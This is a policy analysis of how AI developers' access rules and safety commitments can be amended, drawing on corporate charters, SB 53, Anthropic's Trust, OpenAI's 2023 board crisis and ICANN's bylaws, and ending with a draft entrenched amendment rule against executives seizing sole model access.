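| Remove the review | Mexico, 2024 | The committee abolishes the arbitrator's power to review rule changes while a complaint about one of them is still waiting for a decision. |

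## How access rules can be changed at AI developers in 2026

How an executive could change access rules at an AI company depends on where the company has written them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep theirs in safety policies, customer terms, corporate charters and contracts. Management can rewrite some of these on its own, but others need the agreement of shareholders, trustees or a government.

### Board policies, charters and contracts

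Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations. By default, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, so directors who adopt a safety policy can later repeal it by the same vote. If the policy itself required five of seven votes for repeal, a later majority could dispute that requirement, as the government did in the Trethowan case. The higher threshold is much safer from challenge in the company's charter or bylaws, because Delaware law expressly lets those documents require more than a majority.

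The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state. The board normally has to propose any amendment, and the holders of most of the voting shares have to approve it. If the amendment would reduce the powers of one class of shares, that class usually also votes separately. Shareholders can therefore veto a change to a charter provision, a power they don't have over changes to a board policy.

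Shareholders of a young company may readily agree to change its charter. Willison (2026) compared versions of Anthropic's charter and found that the company had reworded its public purpose, from developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 to "the long term benefit of humanity" in later versions.

When a contract sets access rules, neither party can change them alone unless the contract allows it. But a company can still break the contract and pay damages, and a court might not order it to restore access.

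At the example developer, the board could at any time repeal a policy it had adopted. If Rule A were in the charter, the chief executive would also need shareholder approval to repeal it, though he might control the shareholders too.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. The policy affects access because these safeguards include security around the weights and limits on what the public can do with a model. Under the first version, of September 2023, the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors. The trustees could not veto a change. The October 2024 version kept this procedure, and in both versions Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect.

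The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to stopping training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the original wording, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". It also reports a critic's claim that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", the image Elster used for precommitment.

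Anthropic had already changed another of the 2023 promises by the time it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company ranks safeguards by numbered AI Safety Levels, and it had promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 under level 3 without the detailed warning-sign tests for level 4 that the original commitment required. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require level 4.

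The web page listing the policy's versions did not highlight this change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page discussed it. Anthropic could say it had published the change, but few readers would have noticed it. A rule requiring a company to publish changes is a weak safeguard if the company decides how prominently to publish them.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can reasonably be defended, since a pause by one company may do little good if its rivals carry on. But the pledge was supposed to withstand competition, and the company could withdraw it without the consent of anyone outside its board.

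### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's equivalent

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The framework sets the levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs extra safeguards before OpenAI deploys it or, in some cases, develops it further.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees appointed by the company's leadership, reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, can reverse the decision. OpenAI's procedure is easier to use than Anthropic's because one executive can approve a change unless the committee intervenes, whereas Anthropic's board has to vote for it.

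The same version lets OpenAI lower its requirements without rewriting them. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own after confirming that the risks have changed. It must announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Like the emergency clause imagined for the example developer, this provision makes it easier to avoid a rule than to repeal it.

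Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, internal councils approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. No outside trust or foundation picks Google's directors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

### California's duty to explain a change

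California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its full requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" in which it explains, among other things, how it secures the weights of unreleased models and manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

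Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to this framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. In Barber's terms this is entrenchment by form, because the company still decides whether to make the change. The company can't repeal the requirement. Only the state legislature can, though Congress or a court could override the law. SB 53 therefore binds the company much as the British statute bound the New South Wales parliament.

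The protection is weaker than it was in New South Wales because the 30 days run after the change, so nobody has time to object before it takes effect. The change also remains valid even if the company misses the deadline. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion between July and September 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Publicity about breaking the law would probably harm a company more than the penalty.

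Companies can also keep some of their promises outside the document that the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires, and says it will continue to "evolve" that framework.

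This separation makes sense for a company that wants to promise more than the legal minimum without risking a penalty each time it revises the extra promises, but it leaves those more ambitious promises with less protection. A regulator could argue that a voluntary policy is part of a company's framework, since the statute defines a framework by what a document does. If that argument failed, Anthropic could weaken its voluntary policy without having to explain the change to California.

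Suppose SB 53 covered the example developer and its published framework included Rule B. If four committee members suspended the rule on Monday and restored it on Wednesday, the company would then have about four more weeks to publish the suspension, long after the chief executive had used the model. If the framework referred only to "appropriate access controls", the company could claim that it had changed nothing.

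### Customer terms

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their customer terms in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic announced on 8 October that a revised usage policy would take effect on 12 November. The policy bars the use of Claude in countries that Anthropic doesn't support, and by organisations that are based there or are controlled or majority-owned by people there. OpenAI announced on 21 October that from 20 November it would review services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers that send each request to one of several models.

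Anthropic gave 35 days' notice and OpenAI gave 30. Customers could use that time to complain or find another supplier, but they had no vote. The notice is entrenchment by time only if the company has to give it, because a company that gives a month's notice voluntarily can give a day's notice next time.

Anthropic described its new wording as a clarification of its existing policy. That is accurate if it had always applied the policy to subsidiaries of foreign companies, but if it had given some of them access, the new wording changed who could use Claude. Outsiders can't tell which is true without knowing how Anthropic treated earlier applicants.

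The company and a customer with a negotiated contract both have more power than a customer who accepts the standard terms. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts how the US Department of Defense demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Claude's published constitution did not apply to military versions of the model, so the restrictions depended on the contract.

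Anthropic could refuse because the department could not rewrite the contract alone. The department responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic sued. By several accounts, Claude was still in use during American strikes on Iran in March because it was embedded in military systems. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle how armed forces may use AI. His argument has force because a contract gives a company the right to refuse but doesn't stop a government from punishing it in other ways. The episode also shows that a contractual restriction can survive pressure that would probably have ended a voluntary policy, if the company is willing to accept the consequences.

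### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created its Trust because the usual mechanisms of corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares, called Class T, whose main power is to elect directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees were to elect one of five directors at first, then two, and then three, a majority. They were also entitled to notice of certain key actions, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* sets the notice period at five days.

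The trustees could lose these powers without their consent. Under what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* worked out the thresholds from a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. The thresholds rose as the Trust gained power. From November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a change needed either 85% of the voting power or a combination of votes that included 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Investors with just over 15% of the votes could block a change by the first route.

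Anthropic rearranged its share classes before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In September it asked shareholders to approve a class that would give the founders voting control, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*. It needed their approval because this changed its charter. It had not needed their approval in February to drop its pledge to pause.

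According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the Trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. A company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and on the election of the other directors. Class E shares let employees vote on limited matters.

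Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share and that a majority normally decides. Four people can therefore direct 50.1% of the votes, and four can also change any rule at the example developer. Some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders can't agree, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. The arrangement starts to end if there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and Anthropic buys the share back for nothing after a further 450 days.

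Separate conditions apply to amending the Trust's powers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people whose consent matters most work at the company and are also bound by its access rules. Outside investors had a much larger part in these decisions before the listing. Employees may not follow the founders, and some have resigned from AI companies over safety, but they are less independent of the chief executive than outside investors are.

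Even a secure Trust has little direct control over access. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If Anthropic gave its executives unrestricted use of a model, the trustees would have to find out, replace enough directors and rely on the new ones to reverse the decision. This process is a serious threat to managers who plan to loosen the rules permanently, but it is too slow to stop a three-day exemption.

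The filing also provides for ending both special classes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' share is gone, the directors will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Replacing a majority of such a board normally takes two annual elections, which would slow a hostile buyer. If the Trust's shares went to someone who did not support the company's purpose, the directors would still have to follow its public-benefit provisions. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

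### OpenAI's nonprofit before and after 2023

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 tested whether a board can use its formal powers against a popular chief executive. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and neither employees nor investors had a vote in choosing it. On Friday 17 November, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, from his job and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they published no details.

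Investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. By the following Wednesday, Altman was returning as chief executive and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

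A review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that removing Altman was within the board's broad discretion, although his conduct had not required it. In Hart's terms, the written rule of change gave the board authority, but the people who had to carry out its decisions did not accept that authority. If the directors had insisted, the company might have lost nearly all its staff.

The case is weaker evidence about access rules than about dismissing a leader. Employees had a financial interest in Altman's return because his dismissal put a planned sale of their shares at risk, and few of them would resign over a rule requiring a second signature for access to weights. The directors also made their position harder to accept by explaining so little. A duty to publish reasons might have helped the board, although such a duty usually restrains those in power.

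OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the sole power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have tried to stop the reorganisation but agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments from OpenAI. The company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

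A majority of OpenAI's directors could cancel a policy but not these undertakings, because the attorneys general can enforce the undertakings in court. They are among the few constraints on either company that involve a public official. But an attorney general can agree to relax an undertaking, and both attorneys general are elected, so their successors may have other priorities.

The Foundation is less independent than its legal position suggests. When the reorganisation took effect, its directors were the same people as the company's, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. If the two boards overlap this much, a change approved by the company's board would go to mostly the same people for the Foundation's approval. The notice to Delaware's attorney general also wouldn't cover most changes to access, because a change such as letting executives use a model without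 safeguards doesn't alter the company's governance.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a closer view of its internal practices than any of these arrangements does. CNA reported on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had placed six of its employees at Anthropic. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

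METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

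Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
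- Those in the third tier, which METR occupies, also have access similar to an employee's.

METR has the role that Rule C gives the example developer's auditor. It can't block a change to an access rule, but it may learn of one and can tell the public. An executive who wanted a secret exemption would have to hide it from people working inside the company, or persuade Anthropic to claim it as a permitted redaction. METR has already used its right to publish. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR wanted to publish something that Anthropic badly wanted to keep secret.

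Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, and neither the CNA nor the NDTV report gives how long the arrangement lasts or how much notice is needed to end it. If Anthropic could end the agreement in a week, the agreement would protect METR's existing publication rights better than its future access. METR could still announce publicly that it had lost access, which would deter a company that has just sold shares to the public from ending the agreement.

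### The commitments of 30 November

In a blog post on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models. This is an internal access rule because it keeps the company's own researchers from using a new model for one purpose. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He also recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own.

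Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if security had not improved enough. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

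Anthropic's management could apparently withdraw all these commitments. The news reports attribute them to the chief executive's post and mention no board vote, shareholder vote or agreement with an outsider. If the board has since written the waiting period into a policy, it could also remove it. The 14-day wait applies to using a model, not to changing the rule, so Anthropic could abolish the wait on the day it finished a new model and use that model immediately.

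Anthropic would take a risk by secretly breaching the waiting period. It is now a listed company, and American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important matters. METR's employees may also be able to see when a new model starts to help with research. Neither of these would stop Anthropic from dropping the waiting period openly.

The November delay weakens one criticism of the February policy change. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause but later postponed training, though no incident forced it to. A company can show restraint without being bound to, but outsiders then depend on its managers continuing to want it.

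Grande (2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for tighter rules that day and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. Amodei's proposed law would require developers to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. In a policy statement, OpenAI has offered to work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. A company could withdraw from voluntary standards at any time, but under Amodei's law it could not overrule a regulator who refused to let it start using a dangerous model internally.

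### Which kind of entrenchment each instrument has

The table classifies each instrument by Barber's three kinds of entrenchment. A power to publish or to leave can discourage a change but does not entrench the existing rule, because the company can still change it by its ordinary procedure.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Notice | Who can object | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 procedure) | The board, after consulting the Trust | Publication before the change takes effect | The trustees, without a veto | Form |
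| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | The chief executive or his delegate, on advice from staff | No fixed period before a change | The Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse it | Voting unit, weakly |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | The company | Publication with reasons within 30 days afterwards | California's attorney general, if the company doesn't publish | Form |
| Standard customer terms | The company | 30 to 35 days in late 2026 | Customers, by leaving | Time, if the company has to give notice |
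| Negotiated contracts | Both parties | As agreed | Either party | Voting unit |
| Powers of Anthropic's Trust | Before the listing, 85% of voting power or a combination including 75% of founders' stock; separate conditions since | Five days for certain key actions, under the earlier charter | Shareholders whose votes are needed | Voting unit |
| OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general | OpenAI, with the relevant attorney general's agreement | Advance notice to Delaware of major governance changes | The attorneys general, in court | Voting unit and time |
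| METR's access | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | Not stated in news reports | METR, by publishing | Voting unit, for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | Apparently management | None announced | Nobody with a formal power | None |

Google's framework belongs with the others under SB 53, since the company's internal councils add no outside consent.

These documents contain much more about a company's public promises than about who has access inside it. The companies don't publish a current list of the employees who can use a model without safeguards, the exceptions that managers have granted, or the administrators who can change the permission system. Nor do they normally disclose how individual directors voted on a new version of a safety policy, so an outsider can't tell whether the board was united or nearly rejected it. If an executive at either company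 suspended a rule for two days and then restored it, the published policy would not show the change.

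## Which constitutional devices would work for AI access rules

Several differences between a state and a company determine which constitutional devices an AI developer can use. One is that a company could suspend an access rule for two days in private, while a president could not suspend a term limit that briefly without anyone noticing, because parliaments vote in public and publish what they pass.

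Different voters usually choose different officials in a state, which is why Nigeria's senators could defy a president who had not appointed them. But one group may choose every approver in a company, where the chief executive appoints the managers who grant access and often influences who joins the board.

A company also has no standing court for its internal rules. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, notes that developers write the documents governing their models' behaviour privately and enforce them without third-party oversight. Those documents are public, but part of an access policy has to stay secret because a list of the people who can reach the weights would help a thief. Access rules also age quickly. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Mythos 5 in June, so a rule that named a model could be out of date within two months.

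A company's access rules have two advantages over a constitution. Employees can quit more easily than citizens can emigrate, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do so in 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman, although Forethought warns that strikes may become less effective once AI systems can replace the strikers. A permission system can also block an unauthorised change, which a constitution cannot do. For example, software can delay a new setting until 14 days have passed and two people have entered separate keys. Whoever controls the servers can still replace the software, so Forethought recommends security that works even against senior executives.

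### ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws

ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, has required outside consent for changes to its most important rules, the Fundamental Bylaws, since 2016. That year the United States government gave up its oversight of ICANN's technical functions. The ICANN Business Constituency (2024), which represents business users, traces the bylaws to that transition and to several years of negotiation around it.

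ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) have two tiers. Two thirds of all the directors can change a Standard Bylaw after public comment, and the change takes effect unless the Empowered Community rejects it. This community is made up of five bodies representing groups such as domain name businesses, internet users and governments. A change to a Fundamental Bylaw, such as the one defining ICANN's mission, needs the votes of three quarters of all the directors and then the community's approval. According to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), at least three of the five bodies must approve and no more than one may object.

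ICANN's amendment article is on its own list of Fundamental Bylaws, so ICANN has double entrenchment. Selling substantially all of ICANN's assets requires the same two approvals, which stops the board from escaping the bylaws by transferring its work to another company. The Fundamental Bylaws also let the five bodies inspect certain records, and let any three of them make ICANN hire an outside firm to investigate a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement.

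A dispute over grants tested the procedure. ICANN had raised about $240 million by auctioning contracts for new domain endings, and it planned to give most of the money to worthy causes. A community working group wanted to bar challenges to grant decisions through ICANN's internal appeals, because legal fees would consume money meant for the grants. Barring these challenges required a Fundamental amendment. In July 2023 the board's chair, Sinha (2023), announced that applicants would instead give up their right to appeal in the programme's terms and conditions, which would avoid the need for an amendment. Murphy (2023) reported in *ICANN accused of power grab over $271 million auction fund* that a group representing intellectual property owners formally challenged this, arguing that the board was giving itself the power to block appeals whenever it liked.

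The board next proposed an amendment that would have created a general procedure for exempting programmes from appeals. In May 2024, *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change* (Murphy, 2024) reported that the board was about to drop the proposal because the community would not approve it. A narrower amendment covering only grant decisions replaced it. The board approved that version on 10 November, and the community had consented by 9 January 2025, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025).

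ICANN reported that, as of October 2025, the community had never voted against a Fundamental amendment. The abandoned draft suggests that the community would still reject some amendments, because the board gave up a power it wanted when it expected to lose the vote.

ICANN's record also shows that an amendment rule cannot stop an organisation from breaking a rule it leaves unchanged. The bylaws require regular reviews of the organisation, including an accountability review that ICANN should have started in 2023. The board postponed that review twice without changing the rule, so no amendment procedure applied. According to ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment*, the organisation was "not in compliance" with its own bylaws.

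In 2026 the board adopted an amendment that suspends the duty for 12 months, or 24 at most, after which the duty resumes. The body representing internet users petitioned to reject the amendment, but no second body supported the petition within the seven days allowed. Chew (2026), in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, forwarded one group's reason for declining, which was that the amendment replaced an open-ended breach with a time-limited pause.

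The bodies that must consent to ICANN's amendments have their own members and interests, but a young AI developer would have to find such bodies. ICANN's bodies also can't propose amendments directly, so they can stop the board from weakening a rule but can't make it adopt a stronger one.

### What each device needs

A duty to state reasons works only if someone can check them. A reason such as "security" defeats the purpose of the duty if nobody may ask for the details. A developer can easily write its reasons down but can't publish all of them, so it could give the full version to the auditor and an edited one to the staff. Similarly, when one of the five bodies inspects ICANN's records, ICANN may withhold confidential material but must explain why in writing.

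A delay helps only if someone who learns of the proposal can act before it takes effect. Developers can enforce a delay more reliably than states can, because the permission system can block the change until the wait ends. The wait has to be short at a company that replaces its models every few months. A delay would fail if it had a broad emergency exemption, or if a majority still wanted the change when the wait ended.

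A supermajority rule requires voters who do not all depend on the same person. A company can easily write "five of seven" into a policy, but it is much harder to find five people whom the chief executive can't promote or dismiss. The rule is therefore weakest at companies where the chief executive has the most power over the voters, and these are the companies that need it most.

Outside consent avoids this problem if executives can't choose, pay or dismiss the approver as they please. A developer can create such an approver through its charter, as Anthropic did with its Trust. Choosing who appoints the approver is harder. Stanger once favoured universities to govern AI systems, but in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) now thinks they depend too heavily on the leading developers for computing power and research credits. The approver also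 needs to know enough to disagree with the company.

Tiered amendment rules add almost no burden and let routine changes proceed quickly. They fail when the people proposing a change also choose its tier, or when they can get the same result through a process the tiers don't cover, as ICANN's board tried to do with its terms and conditions.

An unamendable clause suits Rule A and the core of Rule C if the board or the charter imposes it. A friendly interpreter can defeat the clause, as happened in Honduras. Transferring the model to a company without the clause can also defeat it, unless the charter treats the transfer as an amendment.

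An independent reviewer needs the facts, the authority to void a change and enough time to do so before the change takes effect. A developer can provide all three by contract, but its board may be slow to appoint a reviewer. A draft of ICANN's *Annex 7* called for a standing panel of at least seven reviewers with fixed five-year terms, whom ICANN could remove only for specified causes such as corruption. *ICANN picks its first ever Supreme Court* (Murphy, 2024) reported that the board approved the first panel in January 2024, after about a decade of delay. Access rules should therefore block changes while the reviewer's post is empty.

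### Why making loosening harder than tightening can fail

Much of the reasoning about delays and supermajorities supports letting four members of the committee tighten an access rule but requiring more members to loosen one, because a mistaken restriction is easier to undo than a mistaken loosening.

The proposal fails when a restriction applies to everyone except the person in charge. Suppose the chief executive already has properly approved access to an internal model without safeguards. Four members vote to withdraw that model from everybody else, citing a leak. The next day, the same four vote to stop the outside auditor from reading log entries about the model, on the grounds that the entries are sensitive. Both votes reduce access, so both count as tightening and pass four to three. The chief executive now has sole use of the company's most capable system, and nobody outside can see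 what he does with it. This is close to the scenario that Forethought warns about.

A better test is whether a change reduces the number of independent people who can use the system, see how others use it, or check that use by refusing or ending access. A change that reduces any of these numbers belongs in the protected tier. The table applies this test to seven changes.

| Change | Usual label | Use | See | Check | Tier |
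|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive becomes the only user | Tightening | Fewer | Same | Same | Protected |
| The auditor loses the log | Tightening | Same | Fewer | Same | Protected |
| One approver replaces two | Loosening | Same | Same | Fewer | Protected |
| The committee adds a third approver after a theft | Tightening | Same | Same | More | Ordinary |
| The company publishes the weights | Loosening | More | Fewer | Fewer | Protected |
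| Any bank may apply for a version without safeguards | Loosening | More | Same | Same | Ordinary |
| The company closes a hacked evaluator's account | Tightening | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Protected |

The test handles the first five changes well. Publishing the weights falls in the protected tier because the developer can't log or stop the use of copies it doesn't hold. The test misses the danger in the bank example, since a wider group of users makes misuse more likely without concentrating control. It is too strict in the hacked account example, because the company can't spend two weeks on notices while an intruder is using the model. An amendment rule based on this test therefore needs a separate clause for opening dangerous versions to new groups and an emergency procedure for closing access.

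The rule also needs to define "independent". If the developer counted everyone the chief executive can dismiss as one person, it could take the model away from hundreds of researchers without changing the total. The chief executive could also replace ten sceptical researchers with ten assistants if every employee counted separately. Counting reporting lines and outside organisations is a reasonable compromise for use and sight, because a colleague in another department may notice misuse and report it. For checking, a reporting line that ends at the chief executive offers much weaker protection, so at least one of those who can refuse a change should come from outside.

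The number of people with access can also fall without any rule change, as researchers leave and AI systems take over their work. The policy should therefore set a minimum number of independent users as well as control changes to the access rules. Forethought similarly recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent parties.

### A draft amendment rule

The example developer could adopt the following amendment rule. It relies on three outside trustees, who hold a special class of shares so that the charter can give them a separate vote.

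1. Four of the seven committee members can change Rule D, and any other rule when the change is not a protected one.
2. A protected change needs five committee votes and the written consent of two of the three trustees. The committee must give the staff, the auditor and the trustees 14 days' notice and its reasons. The three trustees can shorten the wait if they all agree.
3. A change is protected if it leaves fewer independent people able to use, see or check a model than when the board adopted this policy, or if it opens the weights or a version without safeguards to a new group. This includes any weakening of Rule B. It applies equally to changes in definitions, contracts and software settings.
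4. The committee cannot change or suspend Rule A, or the part of Rule C that lets someone outside the company read a complete record of access.
5. Nobody may use a version without safeguards unless people in two other reporting lines and at least one outside evaluator can use the same version.
6. In an emergency, any two committee members can close access or add an approver at once. They cannot exempt executives from the closure or keep the auditor from the log. The change lapses after 14 days unless it passes by the usual procedure, and nobody may repeat it for the same reason.
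7. Three outside organisations named in the charter each appoint one trustee for five years. None of them may depend on the company for money or computing power. The trustees choose the auditor and an arbitrator, also for fixed terms, and the company pays all their fees in advance.
8. The auditor, any trustee or any two committee members can ask the arbitrator whether a change breaks these clauses. The change stays out of the permission system until she rules, which she must do within ten days. If her post is empty, the change counts as protected. The permission system accepts a protected change only with a trustee's key.
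9. Clauses 1 to 9 belong to the charter. Changing them needs the board, the shareholders and two trustees. Moving a model to another company counts as changing them.

Clause 9 applies to itself, which is double entrenchment. Clause 3 compares each proposal with the original policy, so a series of small exemptions can't add up unnoticed. It also lets four members remove a third approver they had added during a crisis, because the original policy had two approvers.

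The draft requires five votes, not the six considered earlier for Rule B, because with trustee consent also required, a sixth vote would block too many good changes for the protection it adds. As before, we assume that each independent committee member approves a harmful change with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8, and we assume the same for each trustee. At least two of the three trustees then consent to a harmful change 21.6% of the time and to a good one 89.6% of the time. When the chief executive controls three committee votes, requiring five votes plus trustee consent lets through 7.5% of harmful changes, compared with 8.4% for six votes alone. When he controls none, the combination passes 76% of good changes, compared with 58% for six votes alone. If he controls all seven members, a six-vote threshold stops no harmful changes, while the trustees still stop 78% of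 them. These figures overstate the protection from trustee consent if the trustees rely on the same misleading briefing as the committee.

### Testing the draft

Four members can no longer repeat the Monday vote that suspended Rules A and B. Clause 4 prevents them from suspending Rule A, and suspending Rule B would take a fifth vote, two trustees and normally 14 days. The table tests the draft against the five routes incumbents have used.

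| Route | What stops it | What could still defeat the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Control the votes | Two trustees must consent. | The organisations that appoint the trustees come to depend on the company. |
| Lower the threshold | Clause 9 requires the board, the shareholders and two trustees. | The chief executive controls the board and the shares, and two trustees give in. |
| Reclassify the change | Clause 3 covers any change with a protected effect, whatever its name. | Approvers make so many individual exceptions that they create a new rule, and nobody refers it. |
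| Capture the reviewer | The trustees choose the arbitrator, and her term is fixed. | Weak trustees choose a weak arbitrator. |
| Remove the review | A disputed change can't enter the permission system. | An engineer copies the weights without using the permission system. |

Suppose that on a Saturday the security team finds that an intruder has stolen an approver's password and an evaluator's account. Two committee members close the evaluator's account and add a third approver within minutes. If that evaluator was the only outside user of a version without safeguards, clause 5 also suspends the executives' use of that version until another evaluator has access. The company may lose several days of research, but because its leaders gain nothing from an emergency, they have less reason to exaggerate one.

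The draft works less well when access must be widened urgently. If hospitals across a country come under cyberattack, two approvers can give the defensive version to any hospital that meets the existing criteria. Opening it immediately to a new group, such as water companies, requires five members and all three trustees to agree. If one trustee is unreachable, the water companies wait 14 days. The developer could let two trustees waive the wait, but a chief executive seeking a quick exemption would then need to persuade one fewer person.

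Amendment rules cannot prevent every failure. Under pressure, two approvers could still grant the chief executive access without changing any rule. Clause 5 ensures that others can use the same version, and the auditor will see the grant, but neither prevents it. The company could also neglect a duty, as ICANN did with its reviews, or train a model on servers that the permission system doesn't cover. The trustees would learn of such a model only if an employee told them.

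### Courts inside and outside the company

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that developers set up internal courts, with perhaps five to seven full-time members, to interpret the documents describing how a model should behave. Users would flag doubtful responses, and AI would sort the complaints. The court would choose the important cases, invite written arguments from the public and publish reasoned opinions. The developer would then train later models on those opinions.

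The proposal would put the court inside the company because the court's members need technical knowledge and because only the developer can change its model in response to a ruling. This placement is also meant to avoid the problems of the Oversight Board, which Facebook's parent company, Meta, set up to review decisions about users' posts. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years. The proposal attributes this slow pace to the board's part-time members, a power struggle among its trustees, members and administrators, and its position outside a company that could decline its recommendations. By the same account, the board ruled so narrowly that each decision affected few other posts.

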